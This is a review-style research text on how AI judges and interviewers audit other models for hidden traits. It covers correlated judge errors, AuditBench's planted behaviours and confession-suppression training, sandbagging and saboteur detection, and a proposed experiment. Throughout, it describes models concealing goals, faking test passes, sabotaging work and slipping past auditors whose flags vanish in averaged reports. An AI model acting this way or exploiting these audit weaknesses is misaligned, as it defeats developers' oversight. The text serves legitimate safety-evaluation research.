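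A judge can behave this way without any loyalty. If its own answer to a question is wrong, it will mark another model right for giving the same one. A judge that mistakes flattery for kindness would give a flattering target a high score for kindness. An older model that assesses its successor is at particular risk, because the two may have learned the same mistake from similar training.

Using models from other companies may help less than hoped. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to agree if they were accurate overall or shared a developer.

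### Four AI judges of personality

Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, tested a panel of four judge models on personality. They wrote psychological profiles for seven fictional people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. Language models played these people in conversations with an AI adviser. The judges, which hadn't seen the profiles, then used the transcripts to rate each person on ten characteristics, including broad personality traits and ways of coping.

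A single judge's ratings had a reliability of 0.71, and the average of all four judges' ratings had a reliability of 0.91, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. If the judges had agreed only because they all detected the intended profile, their average ratings could have correlated about 0.95 with it (the square root of 0.91). The actual correlation was 0.78 when GPT-4.1 played the parts, and lower for the other three actors. The judges' shared biases may explain some of the gap, but so may imperfect acting and the coarse profiles, which specified only low, medium or high levels of each characteristic.

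Judges sometimes agreed more about one characteristic but rated another more accurately. A single judge's reliability was 0.87 for the broad personality traits and 0.53 for confidence in one's ability to cope. Yet with GPT-4.1 as the actor, the panel's ratings matched the profiles better for confidence (0.94) than for the broad traits (0.82). The difference is uncertain because there were only seven people, but it is a reason to be cautious about using agreement to decide which ratings to trust.

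Fonseca and colleagues also removed each judge in turn. The correlation for GPT-4.1 as the actor stayed between 0.75 and 0.79, and GPT-4.1 remained the most faithful actor every time. This makes it unlikely that one unusual judge produced the result, but it can't rule out an error that all four share, because the remaining three would still make it.

Judges were slightly more accurate about characters played by their own model (0.69) than about those played by others (0.65). The difference could easily be due to chance, and the study was too small to detect a bias of that size reliably. Because it measured how accurately the judges read the characters, it doesn't show whether a judge would be lenient towards its own model's faults.

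### How many independent opinions a panel contains

If judges tend to be wrong about the same cases, a large panel contains fewer independent opinions than it has members. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The denominator is the same as in the Spearman-Brown formula, with the correlation between errors in place of the correlation between ratings. The more the judges' errors go together, the less each new judge adds.

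*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

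All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of cases. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one set of sentences and beat it on two others, once by 84.2% to 77.7%. But a developer needs to know the right answers to identify the best judge. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely improved the panel.

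Mixing weak and strong judges makes a panel more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs where the right choice was known.

| Panel | Error correlation | Independent judges' worth | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
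| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The six strong models above | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from different companies, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. They were still the most accurate panel because they made few errors. The strong models did much worse on 300 pairs that tested judgments of safety. There the panel of eleven was the most accurate, with 71.3% against 68.0% for those three, though the difference could be due to chance. Weak judges seem most worth adding when the strong ones are often wrong, since the two groups tend to be wrong about different cases.

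Counting every vote as separate evidence can also make a small difference between two models look reliable. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs and had ten judges vote on each. In up to 28% of these samples, the difference was significant when the test treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but not when it treated each pair as one observation. A developer comparing two targets should treat each transcript, rather than each vote, as one observation.

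### Models that weight one another's judgments

EigenBench, the method that Chang and colleagues used to separate a judge's "lens" from a target's disposition, also has a way to decide which judges to trust. Each model judges the others' answers without knowing who wrote them. From these judgments, the method calculates T_ij, the share of trust that judge i places in model j, so that each judge's shares add up to 1. A model's final score t is then a weighted average of the trust it receives, and the weights are the judges' own scores:

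t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij

A computer can solve this seemingly circular formula by starting with equal scores and applying it until the scores stop changing. The weighting assumes that models which behave better are also better judges of behaviour. Chang and colleagues think this is probably true of kindness but may not be of plain speaking.

They tested the method on 448 graduate-level science questions, using 15 models and no answer key. It put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order. On kindness, the models disagreed with people about as much as people disagreed with one another. The models' ratings of themselves were much less useful. Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score for kindness, but the others ranked it sixth of eight. They ranked Claude 4 Sonnet third, though it had given itself the lowest score.

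However, the weighting can magnify an error that most of the judges share. Suppose one candid model and two flatterers judge one another, again with invented numbers. The candid model places 60% of its trust in itself and 20% in each flatterer. Each flatterer rates flattery as kindness, so it places 10% in the candid model and 45% in each flatterer, including itself. A plain average gives the candid model 27%. The EigenBench formula gives it 20%, because the flatterers' high scores increase their influence. If candid models were in the majority, the same process would reduce a lone flatterer's influence.

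Weak judges are especially likely to make the same mistake when one feature of a transcript misleads them all, as Fable 5.2's plausible explanations for cheating might. Having one judge check the code would probably help more than reweighting the judges or adding ten more that read only the explanations.

### Behaviour that never appears

If a behaviour never appears in n independent interviews, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. This limit comes from setting the chance of missing the behaviour every time, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for the rate p. Forty-one questions with 25 interviews each make 1,025 interviews, so the limit is about 0.3%. A model with a million conversations a day could still show the behaviour in about 3,000 of them.

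The limit also applies only to behaviour that would appear in an interview. If the behaviour appears a tenth as often in interviews as in ordinary use, the limit for ordinary use rises to 3%. If it appears only when the model has tools and a deadline, 1,025 conversations about the model's circumstances set no limit on how often it occurs.

The interviews may not be independent either. If a behaviour depends entirely on the topic, repeating a question 25 times adds nothing, so the developer has only 41 observations. From these it can conclude only that fewer than about 7% of such topics trigger the behaviour. More interviews would help only if they included new questions.

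### False alarms

As with lie detection, most alarms about an uncommon fault can be false even if the interview is fairly accurate. Suppose an interview catches 70% of targets with a certain trait and wrongly flags 10% of those without it, and 5% of targets have the trait. The share of alarms that are right is

(0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27

Out of 1,000 targets, the interview would correctly flag 35 and wrongly flag 95. For a developer with one new model, the 5% is how likely the fault seemed before the interview.

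A second interview could settle many of these cases if its errors were independent of the first's. It would flag about 25 of the 35 real cases again but only 10 of the 95 false ones, so about 72% of the cases flagged twice would be real. But if both interviewers misread the same harmless habit, such as blunt phrasing, the second might repeat 60% of the first's false alarms. Then only about 30% of the cases flagged twice would be real, hardly better than after one interview. The developer would learn more by checking a different kind of evidence, such as the target's logs, than by asking a similar interviewer to try again.

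## How can such an interview be tested against a known answer?

Researchers can train a known disposition into a model and see whether an interviewer can find it without being told what it is. In the largest test of this kind, an AI interviewer succeeded about a third of the time using conversation alone. That interviewer was almost certainly more capable than its targets, so the test provides little evidence about weaker interviewers.

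Researchers plant a disposition in a model so that they know at least one right answer to check the interview against. Nobody knows a real model's true character, so when an interviewer finds no dishonesty in a new model, the model may be honest or the interviewer may have missed something. Psychiatrists had the same problem, and their LEAD standard still relies on experts who can be wrong.

### Auditing games

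Marks and colleagues proposed this kind of test, called an *auditing game*, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and other teams try to discover it. In the first game, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that goal. Three of the four human teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

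People who have learned the answer can't play the same game again, and expert auditors are scarce. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh for every run. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Besides interviewing the model, the agents could search its training data and inspect its internal activity, and both abilities were key to their success.

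A target that deliberately holds back is harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators couldn't reliably tell which of five models held back under certain conditions.

### How AuditBench plants and hides a trait

A single model with one hidden goal can't show which methods work in general. AuditBench has 56 targets, all versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one target invents citations only when the topic is AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

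Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some targets on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or tested its limits, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the rest on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which researchers had seen PRISM-4 behave that way.

At first, many targets confessed. In a March 2026 summary of the project, the confession rate was about 51% for targets trained on documents and 9% for those trained on demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an automated interrogator to draw out confessions and another model to rewrite the answers without them. They then trained the targets to imitate the rewritten answers. A tougher version of this training also penalised the original confessions, which lowered the rate to 1 or 2%. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of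 hiding them produced 56 targets.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues told it that the target had a planted behaviour and asked it to identify that behaviour. It could write system prompts, send messages and continue conversations, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words), it had to narrow its ideas down to ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each combination of target and tool set.

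The scoring is generous. An interviewer assessing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a report listing ten possible faults, nine of them wrong, would be of limited use to a developer.

### Success by tool and by training method

The three most successful tools make the target write something other than a normal reply. In *text completion*, the target continues a piece of text outside any conversation. In *user sampling*, it writes what the user might say next. In *prefilling*, it has to begin its answer with words the investigator chose, such as the start of a confession. Each tool also has a batch version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the target's responses.

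| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (conversation only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without batches | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The last tool adds a pattern associated with honesty to the target's internal activity. Other tools that read or changed internal activity helped with some targets but never matched the batch tools overall.

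The way a target was trained mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs when targets were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% when they were trained on demonstrations and had the tougher training. On those hardest targets, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered the investigator's success rate.

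The investigator could recognise a target's favouritism towards Anthropic's staff, but it first had to create a situation that would reveal it. In plain conversation it rarely found this behaviour, because it had no reason to say that it worked at Anthropic. With user sampling in batches, the target itself wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The investigator then posed as such a user, saw the praise, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the targets with the milder training.

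### Why the right clue may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator by checking whether their output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't improve the investigator's results, for three reasons.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without batches, the investigator never tried it. When it had prefilling, it tended to choose openings that the target would probably have written anyway. The batch versions worked better largely because the investigator no longer had to decide whether to use the tool or which openings to choose.

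Some tools misled the investigator. Steering towards honesty made targets admit to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then spent time on. Most of Petri's standard scenarios concern sabotage, which few of the targets had learned. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries did help with behaviour that develops over several turns. With them, the investigator found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them.

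The investigator could also have the right clue and draw the wrong conclusion. One target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator took it for sycophancy. Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A tool reported internal activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, and the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

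### A strong auditor and weak targets

Haiku 4.5 was almost certainly stronger than Llama 3.3 70B, which came out about ten months earlier. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note in *Did you lie?* that one capability ranking places this Llama model below a recent Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters. AuditBench therefore tests a strong interviewer on weak targets, not the harder case of an older model interviewing a newer, more capable one.

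The results are still relevant to that case. Even an interviewer that had the advantage was limited by underusing its tools and drawing conclusions too early, and there is no reason to expect a weaker one to make fewer of these mistakes. A stronger target might also recognise the test and behave well until it was over, whereas Llama had learned only to avoid confessing.

### Are planted traits too easy to find?

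Planted traits may be easier to find than natural ones, because training a narrow behaviour into a finished model changes the model in a narrow way. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that in AuditBench's targets these changes lie largely along a single direction in the weights, so comparing a target with the original model can isolate them. A trait that emerged over months of ordinary training might be much more diffuse.

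An interviewer who sees only text can't use this shortcut directly, but some of AuditBench's tools may have benefited from a similar one. Batched text completion found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs with document-trained targets, probably because those targets reproduced the kind of document they had learned from. A model with a natural trait would have no such documents to reproduce. The 35.5% for plain conversation is therefore a better guide to interviewing than the 58% for the best tool.

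Planting a trait can also have side effects that give it away or confuse the investigator. In an early version of AuditBench, faulty training data caused some targets to end their answers with an invented user reply. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues checked. They corrected the data, retrained those targets and repeated the experiments. Spot checks of three retrained targets still found some odd tangents and invented facts, though the targets followed instructions nearly as well as the original model.

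Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their targets may be easier to audit than models whose faults arose naturally. They vary the training because nobody knows which method best imitates a future model, and they distrust any tool that works on only one kind of target. This is reasonable, but all four kinds of target still come from deliberate, narrow training. Bricken and colleagues likewise warn that artificial behaviours may not represent real ones.

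Cooney and colleagues raise a different objection, that a model trained to lie may not actually be lying. A model trained to call the sky green might come to believe it, or might produce the words as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. They then trained 13 models that stated the hidden belief in their private reasoning and denied it in their answers. Three lie detectors that had worked well on models instructed to lie did much worse on these. Their median accuracy fell from 81–85% to 50–65%, where guessing would give 50%. A judge that could read the private reasoning scored 82%, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples whose reasoning revealed the belief.

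This objection matters less for assessing character than for detecting lies. A target that flatters everyone is disposed to flatter, whatever it believes about itself, and an interviewer should be able to find that disposition. But if the target doesn't know that it flatters, we learn little from finding it about how well the interviewer would do against a target that hides something on purpose. AuditBench's targets often confessed before the second stage of training, which suggests that at least some of them could describe their own behaviour.

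### Why clean models are needed

An interviewer who suspects every model will find every planted fault. Researchers can detect this habit only by including models with no planted fault. AuditBench's investigator never had the option to answer that a model had none.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 could conclude that there was no hidden trait when it read answers from an unmodified Llama model. It correctly did so in 49% of attempts with one set of instructions to the target and 53% with another. In the rest, it usually reported a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit most models. If half of all models have a planted trait, and an interviewer reports a trait in 60% of those models and 50% of clean ones, its reports of a trait are right only about 55% of the time.

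Controls are also needed because judges can infer part of a character's psychological profile from the character's background and situation. Fonseca and colleagues had a panel of AI judges rate actor models playing fictional relatives of dementia patients. In one condition, the actors were given a character's background but no psychological profile, and the judges' ratings still correlated between 0.29 and 0.41 with the missing profile. Without this control, the researchers would have overestimated how well the judges read character.

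*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of Anthropic's own audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two were clean, and three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both clean models.

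In its own report, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the sabotage when summarizing single transcripts, but the flags disappeared when it combined thousands of transcripts into averages and an overall report. It elicited the evidence but lost it during judging. A developer can guard against this with little effort by having someone read the worst transcripts instead of relying on averages.

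### Studies that varied the interviewer

At least two studies in 2026 tested interviewers of different strengths against a known answer. In *The Pragmatic Persona*, Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026) gave six target models hidden personas, each with details such as an occupation, personality traits and hobbies. Six interviewer models talked with each target for three to five turns and then described its persona. Some of the targets were newer than their interviewers.

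When the interviewers judged the conversations unaided, the average similarity between their descriptions and the true persona ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. Yang and colleagues then had them follow a fixed procedure of listing the implied links between things the target had mentioned and drawing them as a network. With this procedure, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.78 to 0.90, higher than any unaided interviewer's. The interviewers described larger targets slightly more accurately than smaller ones.

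This result is encouraging for weak interviewers, but the targets were not trained to conceal their personas, and playing a persona usually involves making it noticeable. The study also had no targets without a persona, so it is unclear how high an uninformed guess would score. Because each interviewer judged its own conversations, the results don't separate skill at eliciting evidence from skill at judging it.

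In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used ordinary models and altered versions that no longer refused harmful requests as targets, so they knew which ones should score as less safe. They varied the size of the auditor, the judge and the target independently, using Qwen models with 4 to 122 billion parameters and, for some comparisons, GPT-5. But they left out every combination in which the auditor or judge was weaker than the target, because they assumed that a weaker model can't reliably probe or grade a stronger one. Their results therefore don't show whether a weaker interviewer can assess a stronger model.

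Their results suggest that the choice of auditor matters more than the choice of judge. Judges with at least 35 billion parameters disagreed mainly about how harshly to score, which largely cancels out when comparing two targets. Differences between auditors didn't cancel out, because weak auditors put too little pressure on the targets, while GPT-5 pushed even the safe ones into low scores, so the differences between targets disappeared. Very weak judges were still a problem, as the smallest rated 44% of the serious failures as minor or acceptable, compared with about 10% for the two largest Qwen judges. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) also found that more capable models were better at identifying sabotage from transcripts alone.

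### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal that none of the studies above has carried out. It would measure how a weaker interviewer's success changes as the capability gap between it and the target widens.

The targets would be copies of one strong model, each with a different planted disposition and the tougher training against confession. The researchers would first check in staged situations that each copy behaves as intended. The clean controls would be copies given the same amount of training, but on ordinary conversations, so the interviewer couldn't recognise a planted model by the side effects of training.

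Four interviewers would question these targets. They might score 20 points below the target, 10 below, level with it and 10 above on Epoch AI's index. The interviewers should come from one developer if possible, so that they differ mainly in capability. The result would be a curve relating success to the capability gap, as in the oversight games.

Each interviewer would use three formats:

1. In the free format, it asks whatever it likes.
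2. In the scripted format, it asks fixed questions, stages fixed situations and follows fixed rules for follow-ups.
3. In the third format, it has the same script and also logs of the target's earlier work, which it compares with the answers.

As an extra check on the third format, some interviewers in the proposed experiment should receive a description of the logs without the logs themselves. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave auditors records of how the target had behaved on a related test. Scores for cheating on programming tasks rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. But a short description of the test, without any records, produced most of the rise. The records seem to have helped mainly by showing the auditors what kind of situation to set up.

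Judges, rather than the interviewers, would give the verdicts. Four judges, matching the four interviewers in strength, would read every transcript, and each would name one disposition or answer that nothing was planted. This would give 16 combinations of interviewer and judge for each format without extra interviews. If a weak interviewer with a strong judge missed more planted traits than a strong interviewer with a weak judge, at a similar rate of false alarms, eliciting the traits would be the bottleneck. If a script brought the weak interviewer close to the strong one, developers could keep using older models as interviewers and put their effort into the script.

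### How many cases the experiment needs

Suppose the researchers want to tell an interviewer that identifies 40% of planted dispositions from one that identifies 60%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates and p̄ as their average, the number of cases for each interviewer is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

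With rates of 40% and 60%, this comes to about 97 cases for each interviewer. Fewer may be enough if both interviewers question the same targets. For example, if their results differ on only 30% of the targets, the formula for paired results gives about 57 targets. A larger difference also takes fewer cases to detect, and 24 for each interviewer would be enough to tell 30% from 70%.

These cases have to be independent, so repeated interviews of one model don't count as separate cases. For example, another 64 runs on the concern for animal welfare in AuditBench would mostly have confirmed that this behaviour is easy to find. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) makes the same point about its own 1,500 audits, which covered only 15 kinds of failure.

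The formula for overlapping judges also works for repeated interviews. AuditBench has 896 runs for each set of tools, or 64 for each of its 14 behaviours. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same behaviour, each set of 64 runs is worth about two independent cases, and all 896 about 28. Even unlimited runs on the same 14 behaviours would be worth no more than 28. To reach 97 independent cases, the researchers would have to plant more behaviours, which takes more work than running more interviews.
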